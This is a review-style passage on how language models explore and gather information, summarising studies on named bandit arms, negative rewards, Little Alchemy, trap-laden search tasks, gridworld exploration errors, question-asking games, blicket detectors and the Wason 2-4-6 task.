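The buttons in that game had only letters for names. In most real tasks, an option's name gives some information about it, and language models have learned a great deal about what names usually mean. Harris and Slivkins found this knowledge useful in their exploration test, which had far too many options to try. A model proposed a short list once, before seeing any rewards, and UCB then made every choice from that list for 1,000 rounds. The test therefore isolates the model's ability to suggest options worth trying.

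One version used the ratings of 943 people for 1,682 films. With ten films chosen by Mistral 7B, a small open model, UCB earned an average total of about 735, compared with 570 for ten random films. With 19 films, the model's list earned 675, compared with 617 for a list with one random film from each genre. Models also did well at suggesting titles for scientific abstracts and short answers to philosophical questions. The result for the questions is weaker evidence that general knowledge can narrow a search, because the alternative was to pick random points in a 384-dimensional space that represents meaning, and such points are seldom close to any sensible answer. The film result is stronger evidence, but the experiment did not test whether the model would keep exploring once it received rewards.

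The same knowledge can also stop a model from exploring. *Semantic Bandits* (Austin, Suleman and Cheung, 2026) gave a bandit's three arms informative names and changed nothing else. In the main comparison, the arms gave fixed rewards of 75, 50 and 25, so trying each once was enough to find the best. The prompt listed each arm's average reward so far, so the model didn't have to calculate it.

Some names were ranks (Highest, Intermediate, Lowest), some expressed praise or dislike, such as Phenomenal and Repulsive, and some described options that general knowledge could rank, such as Productive Grassland and Arid Desert. The helpful version gave the best name to the best arm, and the misleading version swapped the names of the best and worst arms. Random strings of characters served as a neutral comparison. The table gives the regret in a clothes-recommendation task, from 0 (always choosing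 the best arm) to 1 (always choosing the worst). UCB, which ignores names, scored 0.15.

| Names | Qwen3 32B | OLMo 3.1 32B | Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random characters | 0.16 | 0.47 | 0.15 |
| Ranks, helpful | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.15 |
| Ranks, misleading | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.22 |
| Descriptions, helpful | 0.04 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Descriptions, misleading | 0.86 | 0.91 | 0.56 |
| Praise or dislike, helpful | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.15 |
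| Praise or dislike, misleading | 0.34 | 0.90 | 0.15 |

OLMo, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, had a regret of 1.00 when the rank labels were misleading. It chose the arm called Highest almost every time, received a reward of 25, and never learned that the other arms gave higher rewards. The model had no average for an arm it had never tried, so it seems to have used the name instead of an estimate.

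Trusting an arm's name sometimes helps. Qwen3's regret was 0.15 lower with helpful ranks than with random characters, because it wasted no steps on poor arms. With misleading ranks, its regret was 0.74 higher. Given these differences, trusting the ranks lowers average regret only if they are right more than about 83% of the time. An agent that tried each of the three arms once could do nearly as well with helpful ranks and far better with misleading ones.

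Austin and colleagues also added a warning that the names might mislead. This tended to increase the number of arms tried only slightly, but adding an instruction to explore as well increased it much more. These additions usually lowered regret when the names were misleading and raised it when they were helpful, though the effect size varied widely between models and tasks. Each condition had only ten runs, so the smaller differences are uncertain. Gemini mostly played like UCB and did badly only with misleading descriptions in the clothing task. Austin and colleagues suggest that it may rely more on names as tasks get harder, but a single task is weak evidence for this.

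### Why negative rewards lead to more exploration

Austin and colleagues then subtracted 100 from every reward, making the arms' rewards −25, −50 and −75. This did not change the differences between arms or the regret from choosing each one. But models that had not already been trying every arm explored much more, and favourable names had less influence.

To find out whether the sign or the size of the reward caused this, they made the model start with the arm with the most attractive name. They varied that arm's reward from −2 to 2 in steps of 0.1 and recorded whether the model switched. Qwen3 and OLMo were much more likely to switch when the reward was below zero. Gemini did so only with descriptive names in the clothing task. The size of the reward had no consistent effect.

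Austin and colleagues attribute the change to conventions in the training text, where a negative number usually means a bad result. An agent that valued every untried arm at zero would behave similarly, staying with an arm that returned 25 and leaving one that returned −25 for an untried one. On this view, the extra exploration comes from a guess about what counts as a good reward, not from the model tracking its own uncertainty. A designer could therefore make the same model look exploratory or greedy just by moving the zero point.

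### What an option makes possible

In bandits, an option is worth trying if it may give a high reward, but in more open tasks it can also be valuable for what it makes possible later. Pan, Xie and Wilson studied this in *Large Language Models Think Too Fast To Explore Effectively* (2025) using Little Alchemy 2, a video game in which players start with water, fire, earth and air and combine elements to make new ones. Of the 259,560 possible pairs of the game's 720 elements, only 3,452, or about 1.3%, produce anything. All the early combinations work, but success becomes rarer as the player's collection grows.

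Empowerment, as Pan and colleagues use the term, is the potential of an element to produce further elements. The element "human" leads to 83 new elements and "alien" to only one, so "human" has far more empowerment. For a pair of elements $A$ and $B$, the definition is

$$E(A,B) = P(A \text{ and } B \text{ combine}) \times \sum_i P(\text{result is } i)\,E(i)$$

where $E(i)$ is the empowerment of element $i$. The probabilities and values came from a neural network that earlier researchers had built to study human players. Pan and colleagues also gave each element an uncertainty score of $\sqrt{\log T/(t_e+1)}$, where $T$ is the number of trials and $t_e$ is how often the player has used the element. Like UCB's bonus, it is high for options that the player has seldom tried.

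One study compared five models with records of 29,493 human players in a game where players combine elements to discover new ones. Over 500 trials, people discovered 42 elements on average. The 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 found 9, the 70-billion-parameter version found 25, and GPT-4o found 35. Two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o1, found 85 and 177. Some of their lead could come from memory, since working combinations for the game are easy to find online.

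A regression then estimated how strongly empowerment and uncertainty predicted which elements a player would use. Both predicted people's choices. Empowerment had almost no weight for most of the models, but it had more weight for o1 than for people. Raising the temperature made the other models repeat fewer old pairs and gave uncertainty more weight in their choices, but the weight of empowerment did not change, and most of the new pairs failed. In terms of the four steps, these models tried unfamiliar options but were poor at valuing them.

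### Does the model choose too early?

Pan and colleagues explain this with evidence from inside Llama 3.1 70B, which processes its input in 80 successive layers. For each layer, they trained a sparse autoencoder, a small network that re-describes the model's internal activity as a set of separate features, only some of which are active at a time. The feature that best matched uncertainty was at layer 2, with a correlation of 0.73, and the one that best matched empowerment was at layer 72, with a correlation of 0.55. The feature that best predicted the model's choice was at layer 1. The researchers conclude that the model decides before it has processed empowerment, and so "thinks too fast".

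The measurements suggest that the model represents empowerment in some form, but they are much weaker evidence about when it computes its choice. If the model tends to pick elements it has seldom used, any early feature that reflects past use will predict its picks, even if later layers mostly determine them. The layer with the highest correlation is only where a single feature best matches empowerment, so information about empowerment could be present earlier but spread over many features.

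Pan and colleagues' own intervention counts against a strict version of the claim that the model's choice is final at layer 1, because setting the empowerment feature at layer 72 to zero further reduced empowerment's influence on the model's choices. Setting the uncertainty feature to zero made most of the model's answers invalid, so that feature seems to do something more basic than guide exploration, such as helping the model read the task.

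The smaller Llama model gives only partial support. Uncertainty again came first, at layer 7, and empowerment last, at layer 22, but the choice was most predictable at layer 15 of 32, about halfway through the network, not early. Removing the empowerment feature had very little effect on this model.

If this explanation is right, a chain of thought should help, because the model runs the text through all its layers again for each new word, so information that appears late in one pass can influence the next. The two reasoning models did score highest. But when Pan and colleagues asked GPT-4o for a chain of thought and gave it explicit advice on strategy, it averaged 43 elements, which they did not count as a significant improvement. With only five runs per setting, they could have missed a moderate gain, but 43 is still about half of DeepSeek-R1's score and a quarter of o1's. Extra passes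 through the layers therefore can't be the only reason for the reasoning models' lead.

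## Exploration in gridworlds, text games and search problems

In a maze, unlike in a bandit, an agent has to travel to an option to inspect it, and it can't recover the steps it uses on a dead end. It also has to read its position correctly, remember where it has been and plan a route. If a model is bad at any of these, its errors may be mistaken for a weak tendency to explore. Results are therefore easiest to interpret when the search requires little reading, memory or planning.

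### Three searches with traps

In *Failing to Explore*, JafariRaviz, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) gave models three search tasks, each with a fixed query budget. The score is the best value found divided by the best possible value, so a bad query only uses up one unit of budget, and an agent gains nothing by settling early. Each task contains a trap, a mediocre solution that is easy to find.

The first task is to find the peak of a hidden function. The model names a number $x$ between 0 and 10 and receives $f(x)$, where

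$$f(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{8} h_i \exp\left(-\frac{(x-c_i)^2}{w_i}\right)$$

This is a row of eight hills with heights $h_i$, centres $c_i$ and widths $w_i$. Seven hills have heights between 1 and 5. The eighth has height 20 but is so narrow that it rises above the others in only about a fortieth of the range. A run that ends on the tallest of the low hills scores about 0.25.

In the second task, the model searches a tree of 772 nodes with hidden values. It sees how the nodes connect but can query only neighbours of nodes it has already queried. The starting node leads to six gateways, each with five long chains behind it. Three gateways are traps, where values rise quickly at first and then barely increase. Through the other three, values start lower but rise by 4 at every node, up to 45.

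The third task is a logic problem with 15 true-or-false variables and 120 hidden clauses, each satisfied only if all its conditions hold. The model proposes values for all the variables and learns how many clauses they satisfy. Eighty of the clauses are copies of a single "gold" clause, whose four variables appear nowhere else. A proposal that doesn't satisfy the gold clause can't score above 40/120, or 0.33. Progress on the other clauses doesn't help the model find it, and a random proposal has a 1 in 16 chance of satisfying it.

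For comparison, JafariRaviz and colleagues wrote a rule of a few lines for each task. For the hidden peak, the rule uses 80% of its budget on queries spread evenly over the range and the rest near the best point. For the tree, it picks the next node at random, favouring nodes whose parents have high values. For the logic problem, it makes random proposals for half the budget and then changes one variable at a time in the best proposal. The table gives average scores with 48 queries.

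| Player | Hidden peak | Tree | Logic problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple rule | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.84 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 0.72 | 0.63 | 0.78 |
| GPT-5 mini, minimal reasoning | 0.77 | 0.64 | 0.67 |
| GPT-5 mini, medium reasoning | 0.58 | 0.54 | 0.66 |
| GPT-5 nano, minimal reasoning | 0.31 | 0.69 | 0.62 |
| GPT-5 nano, medium reasoning | 0.48 | 0.68 | 0.54 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 0.41 | 0.63 | 0.62 |
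| Qwen3 8B | 0.59 | 0.68 | 0.48 |
| Qwen3 8B, with reasoning | 0.29 | 0.70 | 0.54 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.27 | 0.91 | 0.39 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.33 | 0.71 | 0.45 |

The simple rule had the highest score in every column. Most of the tree scores are close to what a player would get by choosing a gateway at random and following one chain to its end. That player would reach 45 half the time and about 16 otherwise, for an average score of 0.68. The full GPT-5 ran only at its lowest reasoning setting, so these results don't show how it would perform with more reasoning, although medium reasoning did not reliably help the smaller models.

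The designers of the traps also wrote the rules that avoid them, but the rules don't depend on careful tuning. On the hidden peak, any version of the rule that spent at least half its budget on spread-out queries beat every model. A bigger concern is that the table uses only one instance per task. When JafariRaviz and colleagues moved the tall hill from 1.3 to 6.2 and changed the low hills slightly, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite went from 0.41 to 0.85 and GPT-5 mini fell from 0.77 to 0.56, so rankings of the models mean little. The gap between the models and the rules is better supported, at least for Qwen2.5 7B, which averaged 0.23, 0.66 and 0.42 over 50 instances of each task, compared with 0.75, 0.92 and 0.77 for the rules.

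### One failed run, and what more queries would have bought

JafariRaviz and colleagues plot a failed run by Qwen2.5 7B on the tree. The model entered a trap gateway, which has a value of 2, compared with 1 for a good gateway. The next six nodes have values from 3 to 8, so each query seemed to confirm the choice. After that, the value rises by only 1 every four nodes. The model still followed the chain to its end, which used most of its 48 queries and left it with about 16.

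One more step past a good gateway would have revealed a value of 5, compared with 3 at the same depth in the trap. Checking all six gateways and one node behind each takes 12 queries, and following a good chain to its end takes ten more, so the best node could have been found in 22 queries.

But the format of the task may have encouraged this failure. After each query, the program listed the nodes that had just become available, which inside a chain meant only the next node down. To turn back, the model had to find an alternative earlier in the log. Scores rose when the researchers periodically replaced the log with a summary, or split the budget among independent runs (both discussed in a later section).

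The hidden-peak task gives better evidence of a failure to explore, because the log is just a list of number pairs and the model has no route to plan. In one plotted run, Qwen2.5 7B spread its first six queries over the range and put the other 42 near low hills.

A model that settles this early should gain little from a larger budget. JafariRaviz and colleagues tested Qwen2.5 7B and GPT-5 mini over a range of budgets, and both improved more slowly than the rules. On the tree, Qwen2.5 7B scored 0.71 with 36 queries and 0.72 with 60. But GPT-5 rose from 0.58 to 0.77 over the same budgets, while the rule, already at 0.94, had little room to improve. On the hidden peak, GPT-5 fell from 0.85 with 36 queries to 0.72 with 48. This drop may be partly chance, since each score is an average of 50 runs.

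### Counting errors on a partly hidden map

A final score doesn't show which steps were wasteful, so Park, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Exploration and Exploitation Errors Are Measurable for Language Model Agents*, classify each step using only the agent's path. Their agent moves around a grid and learns what a cell contains only by entering it. Some cells hold tasks with prerequisites, so an agent that arrives too early must complete other tasks first and return. The agent succeeds if it completes the goal task in at most three times as many moves as the grid has open cells. The tasks have random names such as D7UX, so general knowledge doesn't help.

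A task is pending if the agent has found it and met its prerequisites but has not completed it. The frontier is the set of unvisited cells next to visited ones. Pending tasks and the frontier together determine which cells are sensible targets.

| Situation | Targets | An error counts as |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing pending | Frontier | Exploration error |
| Goal task pending | Goal cell | Exploitation error |
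| Other tasks pending, no frontier left | Cells of pending tasks | Exploitation error |
| Other tasks pending, frontier left | Frontier and cells of pending tasks | Both |

Let $p_t$ be the agent's cell at step $t$, $T_t$ the set of targets and $d$ the shortest distance between two cells. A step makes a gain if it enters a target or moves closer to at least one:

$$p_{t+1} \in T_t \quad \text{or} \quad d(p_{t+1}, z) < d(p_t, z) \text{ for some } z \in T_t$$

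A step without a gain is an error. But when there are several targets, an agent could pace back and forth between two of them forever and make a gain at every step. Park and colleagues therefore add a "stale score", which covers the steps since the agent last entered a new cell or completed a task:

$$S_t = (|E| - |V| + 1) + \sum_{e \in E} \max(m(e) - 2, 0) + \sum_{v \in V} \max(m(v) - 2, 0)$$

Here $V$ is the set of cells the agent has visited in that time, $E$ is the set of connections it has crossed between them, and $m$ is the number of times it has used each one. The bracket counts closed loops, and the two sums count every use beyond the second. If there are several targets, a step that raises $S_t$ is an error even if it makes a gain. Entering a new cell or completing a pending task is never an error.

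Suppose an agent walks along a corridor of three familiar cells, from A to B to C and back to A. The score stays at 0, because going into a dead end and out again is ordinary backtracking. If the agent then returns to B, it visits B for the third time and crosses the connection from A for the third time, so the score rises to 2 and the step counts as an error. Going on to C raises the score to 3 and counts as another error. Some repetition goes unpenalized. An agent circling a block of four cells gets an error for closing the loop, but the stale score doesn't rise again until the end of the second lap.

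The exploration error rate is the number of exploration errors divided by the number of steps in which exploring was a sensible choice. The exploitation error rate is calculated the same way, from exploitation errors and the steps in which exploiting was a sensible choice.

### What a correlation across models can show

Park and colleagues tested 13 models: three versions each of GPT-4.1, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 and Claude 4, plus OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B. The best model reached the goal in every run. A straight-line fit between success rate and the logarithm of exploration error had an $R^2$ of 0.947, so exploration error accounts for nearly 95% of the variation in success among these models. For exploitation error, $R^2$ was only 0.006.

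Exploration error predicts success well on these maps, but the strong fit does not show that better exploration caused the success. A model that reads coordinates well and remembers its path will probably make fewer exploration errors and also do better at the rest of the task. The task design also links the two measures, because an agent can't complete a goal it hasn't found. Failure can itself raise the error rate, because a successful run stops at the goal, while an agent stuck in a loop keeps making errors until its budget runs out.

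The weak fit doesn't show that exploitation is unimportant, either. An agent can make exploitation errors only when it has something pending. A model that discovers little seldom has anything pending, so it can have a low exploitation error and still fail. Park and colleagues warn that both rates depend on the path the agent took, and they treat the rates as descriptions of behaviour rather than complete measures of quality.

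Changing the instructions while keeping the model fixed gives better evidence about causes. Adding one sentence that told GPT-4.1 to prioritize unvisited cells raised its success rate from 63% to 80% and lowered its exploration error from 0.123 to 0.099. A sentence favouring pending tasks lowered success to 50%. So more exploration did help this model. The instruction to explore also reduced exploitation error almost as much as the instruction to exploit did, which suggests that the two error rates don't measure fully separate abilities.

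Models with equal success rates can also explore differently. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both succeeded every time, but in the second half of a run Gemini kept visiting new cells on its way to the goal, while Claude tended to return through cells it had already visited.

### Loops and dead ends in unknown grids

Sandfuchs, Melchert and Frochte (2026), in *LLMs for Text-Based Exploration and Navigation under Partial Observability*, gave the model much less to remember by showing it a map of 19 by 21 characters at every step. The map showed the agent's position and all the walls and open cells revealed so far, with question marks elsewhere. Each move revealed the 5-by-5 square around the agent. In one task, the model had to reveal the whole map within 400 steps, and in the other it had to reach a goal whose location it knew. The easy layout had one barrier, the medium one had an S-shaped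 channel with shallow bays, and the hard one was a maze with dead ends.

The table gives results for six of the nine models without worked examples in the prompt, from about a dozen runs each.

| Player | Map revealed (easy / medium / hard) | Goal reached (easy / medium / hard) |
|---|---|---|
| Random moves | 54% / 46% / 36% | 8% / 3% / 8% |
| GPT-5 | 100% / 100% / 89% | 100% / 100% / 100% |
| GPT-5 mini | 99% / 99% / 63% | 100% / 0% / 100% |
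| GPT-OSS-120B | 100% / 99% / 59% | 100% / 100% / 100% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 44% / 42% / 43% | 30% / 0% / 30% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 40% / 17% / 21% | 100% / 0% / 0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 35% / 16% / 16% | 100% / 0% / 0% |

Several models revealed less of the map than random moves did. Sandfuchs and colleagues trace this to a preference for moving up and right, which was strongest in the weaker models and in the task without a goal. Such a model ends up in a corner with walls above and to the right and repeats the same moves for tens of steps, sometimes more than 100, whereas random moves eventually get out.

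The prompt may have made these loops harder to escape. It included only the current and previous maps, so nothing in it distinguished a model's tenth visit to a corner from its first. Sandfuchs and colleagues kept the history short because longer histories had also caused looping in their trials.

In the maze, an agent has to back out of dead ends to see the whole map, and even GPT-5 missed 11% of it. With five worked examples in the prompt, GPT-5 revealed everything. When heading for the goal, many models went straight up through the centre, which looks like the shortest route from the start but isn't.

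GPT-5 averaged 26, 48 and 32 steps to reach the goal on the three layouts, where the shortest routes take 26, 25 and 24. Some of the extra steps were unavoidable, because the shortest route assumes a full map and GPT-5 had to discover the map as it moved. Sandfuchs and colleagues deliberately did not include a standard planning program for comparison, so there is no way to tell how many of GPT-5's steps were mistakes.

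### Separating exploration from memory, reading and planning

Park and colleagues tested how much of the exploration error comes from memory. A program added a summary to each prompt, listing the visited cells, the frontier, the known obstacles and the pending tasks. Although all of this could be worked out from the log, GPT-4.1's exploration error fell from 0.297 to 0.053, and its success rate rose from 63% to 93%. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite's success rate rose from 52% to 89%. (GPT-4.1's starting error was 0.123 in the test of instructions, so absolute error rates from different experiments aren't comparable.) Many apparent exploration errors therefore seem to be failures to keep track of this information. The summary may also have worked partly as a hint to visit the unvisited cells it listed.

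Newer models also benefit from a map. *MNIST-PRO* (2026) turns images of handwritten digits into a world that an agent sees one part at a time. Gemini 3.6 Flash revisited places in 16.3% of its moves with a text description of its state and in 6.1% with a grid map. GPT-5.6 Terra covered 81% of the pen strokes with a map, compared with 71% with all its earlier views instead. But on a harder level, it still spent 46% of its moves on revisits with the map. GLM-4.6V, an open model, covered less than half of the strokes even with the map. Forgetting can't fully explain the failures of GPT-5.6 Terra and GLM-4.6V. They may misread the map, or read it correctly and choose badly, and coverage and revisit counts can't distinguish between these causes. Claude Fable 5 searched thoroughly with either format.

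Planning can fail even when exploration succeeds. In Sandfuchs and colleagues' medium layout, GPT-5 mini revealed 99% of the map when asked to explore but never reached the goal when asked to navigate. It could evidently move through the channel, so the problem must be in how it headed for a known goal. Gemma 3 showed the opposite pattern on the easy layout. It always reached the goal but revealed only 40% of the map when asked to explore, apparently because it couldn't find a direction without a goal.

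In text games, where an agent types commands such as "go to cupboard", researchers often identify poor exploration by counting repetitions. *Co-Evolution of Policy and Internal Reward for Language Agents* (2026) labels a run as looping if the agent repeats an action five times in a row or one action makes up at least half the steps. Eight needless returns to the same places count as redundant exploration. These thresholds are easy to apply, but they don't show whether the agent forgot what it had seen or had no better plan.

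*Look Before You Leap* (2026) separates exploration from task completion in ALFWorld, a text game about household tasks. One agent explores for a limited number of steps, and a second agent then attempts the task using what the first one learned. The second agent is always the same untrained Qwen3 4B model, so differences in success must come from the information collected rather than from skill in carrying out the task. In a separate test where models played the game directly, a model trained only to complete tasks recovered from none of its errors, while one also trained to explore recovered from 20%.

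*Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2026) makes a similar comparison in web browsing. It aligns successful and failed runs of the same task at the states they share to find the first step that leads to failure. For most agents, this step was opening the wrong item's page. Agents that finished too early had usually not examined the current page closely enough or had looked at too few other pages, so early commitment also occurs outside artificial grids.

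## Asking questions and running experiments

Each step in a bandit task provides both a reward and evidence, while a question in a guessing game or a scientific test provides only evidence. Exploring in the second kind of task doesn't require giving up any reward, so poor play usually means the model chose uninformative tests or drew the wrong conclusions from good ones. The button game of Guiomar and colleagues was a task of the second kind.

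### How much a question is worth

Information theory measures uncertainty in bits. If $N$ candidates are equally likely, the uncertainty is $\log_2 N$ bits. The expected information gain of a question $q$ is the uncertainty now minus the average uncertainty after the answer:

$$\text{EIG}(q) = H - \sum_a P(a)\,H_a$$

Here $H$ is the current uncertainty, $P(a)$ is the probability of answer $a$, and $H_a$ is the uncertainty that would remain after it.

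With 16 equally likely candidates, the uncertainty is 4 bits. A question that splits them evenly leaves eight candidates whatever the answer, so the uncertainty falls to 3 bits and the gain is exactly 1 bit. A guess at one candidate is right with probability 1/16, which gains all 4 bits. Otherwise it leaves 15 candidates and gains only $\log_2(16/15) \approx 0.09$ bits. The average is

$$\tfrac{1}{16} \times 4 + \tfrac{15}{16} \times 0.093 \approx 0.34 \text{ bits}$$

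Four even splits always identify the target, while guessing one candidate at a time takes about eight questions on average. Guessing becomes worthwhile near the end, because a guess between two remaining candidates is also an even split. *BED-LLM* (2025), a method for choosing questions this way, guesses directly only if one candidate remains or if the guess is the most informative question.

Unreliable answers reduce the gain. Grand, Pepe and colleagues (2025), in *Shoot First, Ask Questions Later?*, give the formula for a yes-or-no question whose answer is wrong with probability $\varepsilon$:

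$$\text{EIG} = h(\varepsilon + (1-2\varepsilon)p) - h(\varepsilon), \qquad h(x) = -x\log_2 x - (1-x)\log_2(1-x)$$

where $p$ is the probability that the true answer is yes. If one answer in ten is wrong, an even split is worth only 0.53 bits.

### Twenty questions without any to spare

In *Playing log(N)-Questions over Wikipedia Abstracts*, Potash (2026) tested six recent models on a guessing game. One copy of the model sees the opening paragraphs of $N$ Wikipedia articles and has to identify which article is the secret target. It gets exactly $\log_2 N$ yes-or-no questions, the fewest that can guarantee success. A second copy answers, seeing only the target and the question. Each model played 68 games, with between 4 and 1,024 articles per game.

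| Model | "Yes" answers to the first question | Most bits this share allows | Games won |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 49% | 1.00 | 56 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 41% | 0.98 | 55 |
| Grok 4.6 | 34% | 0.93 | 51 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 49% | 1.00 | 49 |
| GLM-5.3 | 44% | 0.99 | 45 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 22% | 0.76 | 28 |

Questions that split the articles evenly should get about as many yeses as noes. Claude Opus 5 opened games of both 16 and 1,024 articles by asking whether the subject was an individual human being. GPT-5.6 Sol opened one large game by asking whether the subject's name began with a numeral or a letter from A to G. Alphabetical questions can split any list exactly in half, and GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 used them for more than a fifth of their questions on sets of 64 articles or more.

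Potash reports a correlation of 0.88 between the bits in the table and the share of games won, but this depends entirely on Claude Opus 5. Among the other five models, the correlation is about zero. A low share of yeses can also come from wrong answers. Three language models acting as judges agreed on 34 answer errors by Claude Opus 5, and in 32 of them it had answered "no" about something stated in the article's first sentence. Answer errors accounted for 82% of its losses, so its low score reflects the quality of its questions less than the table suggests.

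Among the five stronger models, losses because the questions never separated the target from another article outnumbered losses from answer errors by 1.7 to 1. All six models almost never named an article that the answers had ruled out, so they were good at drawing conclusions in this game and mostly had trouble getting the right evidence.

The five stronger models together won 95% of games with four articles but only 55% with 1,024. The failure rate per round stayed roughly level, so they lost the longer games mainly because more rounds had to go right. The questioner also cannot detect a wrong answer, so after one it keeps dividing a set that no longer contains the target.

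### Stopping before the answer is settled

Real requests seldom specify how many questions a model may ask, so the model has to judge how much it still needs to know. In *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built problems in which the model needs up to four missing facts to find the answer. In the logic problems, the model can ask for facts from a fixed list, so the researchers know exactly which ones it needs.

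The models nearly always detected that information was missing, and answered that they had enough in only 0.6% of the logic problems. But when two facts were missing, they underestimated the number about four times as often as they overestimated it. They were even worse at choosing the right facts. No model picked exactly the right set in more than 40% of problems with two missing facts, or 20% with three, and telling the models how many they needed helped only modestly.

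Huang and colleagues mainly measure final sufficiency, which is whether the facts a model has collected determine the answer, whatever answer it gives. They avoid judging its questions by the final answer, because a model can guess well. On an existing medical test, a 30-billion-parameter model was right in 60% to 70% of cases before asking anything. When the researchers supplied all the missing facts, the models solved the logic problems correctly, so their failures on those problems came from what they asked and when they stopped asking.

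A poor first question did little harm if the model kept asking. For 12 of 14 models, runs that first asked for a needed fact in their second question finished within five percentage points of runs that did so in their first. Continuing to ask mattered more when more facts were missing. In a set of medical decision trees, models that asked questions in the wrong order were less accurate, even when they eventually collected every relevant finding.

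### Good questions and wrong conclusions

Huang and colleagues also had models play twenty questions, an open-ended guessing game. Some models found the target much more often than others whose questions had similar expected information gain. The researchers then gave different models the same finished dialogues and asked each to name the object. Stronger models did better, so some of the failures came from poor inference. Most models narrowed the possibilities quickly at first but struggled to distinguish between the similar candidates that remained.

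Better questions usually shorten a game. *GuessingGame* (2025) found that a one-standard-deviation increase in information gain was associated with a 43% reduction in expected game length. But information per question can be a misleading measure, as a city-guessing experiment in *Do Reasoning Models Ask Better Questions?* (Pedrozo, Soares and de Oliveira, 2026) illustrates. Qwen3 8B had up to 30 turns to identify one of 40 large cities. When it could not see the list of remaining cities, it won 94% of games and gained 0.41 bits of information per turn with reasoning on, compared with 8% and 0.17 bits with reasoning off.

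Pedrozo and colleagues conclude that reasoning helps a model ask better questions. But Qwen3 8B without reasoning gained 4.95 of the 5.32 bits needed to single out a city. In most games its questions must have left very few candidates, yet it didn't name the right one. It used nearly all 30 turns, many of them when there was little left to learn, which lowered its average gain per turn. Another copy of Qwen3 8B kept the list of remaining cities, and its mistakes could affect these figures. The 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 models allow a fairer comparison, since both won every game when they could see the list. The reasoning version gained 0.78 bits per turn and the other 0.70, so reasoning seems to have improved the questions only slightly.

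Grand and colleagues improved only the model's questions, not the rest of its play. In their version of Battleship, the player can ask up to 15 yes-or-no questions about an 8-by-8 board and fire up to 40 shots at hidden ships. Llama 4 Scout wasted 18.5% of its questions on things it could already have worked out, and GPT-4o wasted 14.6%. A program then had each model propose several questions and picked the one with the highest expected information gain. This nearly eliminated the wasted questions, but the models' targeting scores, measured from 0 to 1, rose by less than 0.03 from their starting points of 0.37 for Llama 4 Scout and 0.45 for GPT-4o.

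These two models evidently could not turn better answers into better shots. GPT-4o's score rose to 0.78 when the program also chose the shots and decided when to ask. GPT-5 scored 0.72 without help and gained little from having its questions or shots chosen for it. It also spread out its questions, asking about eight per game, as the 42 human players did. Llama 4 Scout tended to use all 15 questions at the start.

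### The blicket detector

A scientist can run experiments as well as ask questions. Developmental psychologists study this with the blicket detector, a machine that lights up when certain objects, called blickets, are placed on it. One blicket is enough to light the machine under an "any" rule, while an "all" rule requires every blicket to be on it at once. The player tries combinations of objects and then has to name the blickets and the rule.

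The two rules require different tests. Suppose a player knows the rule and that two of four objects are blickets, which leaves six possible pairs. Under the "any" rule, a single object lights the machine half the time, so testing one gives 1 bit of information. Under the "all" rule, a single object never lights the machine, so testing one gives no information. Testing two objects gives 0.65 bits, because only one pair in six works. Testing three gives 1 bit, because the machine lights only if the object left out is not a blicket. A player who tests only single objects will therefore do well on "any" rules and badly on "all" rules.

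Samiei, Yiu and colleagues (2026) compared people and six models on this task in *Human Adults and LLMs as Scientists*, using four objects and a new name for the blickets. One group of 102 adults chose their own tests. Another 102 each watched the tests and results of someone in the first group. Each model chose its own tests in 48 trials, 24 with each rule. The table gives the share of players who got both the objects and the rule right.

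| Player, choosing its own tests | "Any" rule | "All" rule |
|---|---|---|
| People | 94% | 67% |
| GPT-5 | 100% | 92% |
| GPT-5 mini | 96% | 63% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 79% | 42% |
| DeepSeek's reasoning model | 100% | 33% |
| o4-mini | 75% | 25% |
| DeepSeek's chat model | 46% | 4% |

Choosing their own tests helped people most clearly on the "all" rule, where 69% of those who chose identified the exact set of objects, compared with 45% of those who watched. Both groups saw the same tests and results, so better evidence can't explain the difference. Samiei and colleagues suggest that people learn more from tests aimed at the hypotheses they have in mind, though the watchers may also have paid less attention. Another 102 people proposed tests but received the results of someone else's. Among those who faced the "all" rule, only 12% found the right objects, though the mismatch may itself have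 confused them.

Samiei and colleagues also conclude that models do not consistently gain from choosing their own tests, but their experiment cannot establish this because no model played the watching role. Most models fell short of the "top" human players, but that comparison means little because the study defined this group as people who got everything right. GPT-5 did better than the average adult on the "all" rule, although its 24 trials covered only six arrangements of blickets, each repeated four times.

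All six models did worse on the "all" rule, as people did. *Separable Pathways for Causal Reasoning* (Alderete, Benthall and colleagues, 2026) describes experiments published in 2025 in which language-model agents reliably inferred "any" rules but failed on "all" rules. Adults show the same bias, while young children are more open to both kinds of rule. The six models may have done worse because they favor "any" rules or because they tend to test too few objects together. Samiei and colleagues tracked how many hypotheses each player's tests had left open, but they do not report how often a model answered wrongly when only one remained, which would distinguish bad inference from bad experiments.

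### Testing a guess by trying to break it

A model may also choose its tests badly because it already favours one explanation. Confirmation bias is the tendency to look for evidence that supports a belief and not for evidence against it. In a 1960 experiment, Peter Wason told 29 people that the numbers 2, 4, 6 fitted a hidden rule, and asked them to find the rule by proposing other triples. Someone who guesses "even numbers going up by two" and tries 8, 10, 12 is told "yes" and becomes more confident in the guess. But the rule was any increasing sequence, and only a triple that breaks the guess, such as 1, 2, 3, would have revealed the mistake.

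*Failing to Falsify* (Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues, 2026) adapted this game for language models. Each game began with a triple that fitted four different rules. For up to 45 rounds, the model stated its guess at the hidden rule, proposed a triple and learned whether the triple fitted the hidden rule. The study measured confirmation bias by dividing the number of tests that contradicted the model's guess by the number that agreed with it, so a lower ratio indicates more bias. With the standard prompt, all eleven models had ratios below 1 (counting Qwen3 models with and without reasoning separately). Qwen3 32B with reasoning had a ratio of 0.14, or about one contradicting test in eight.

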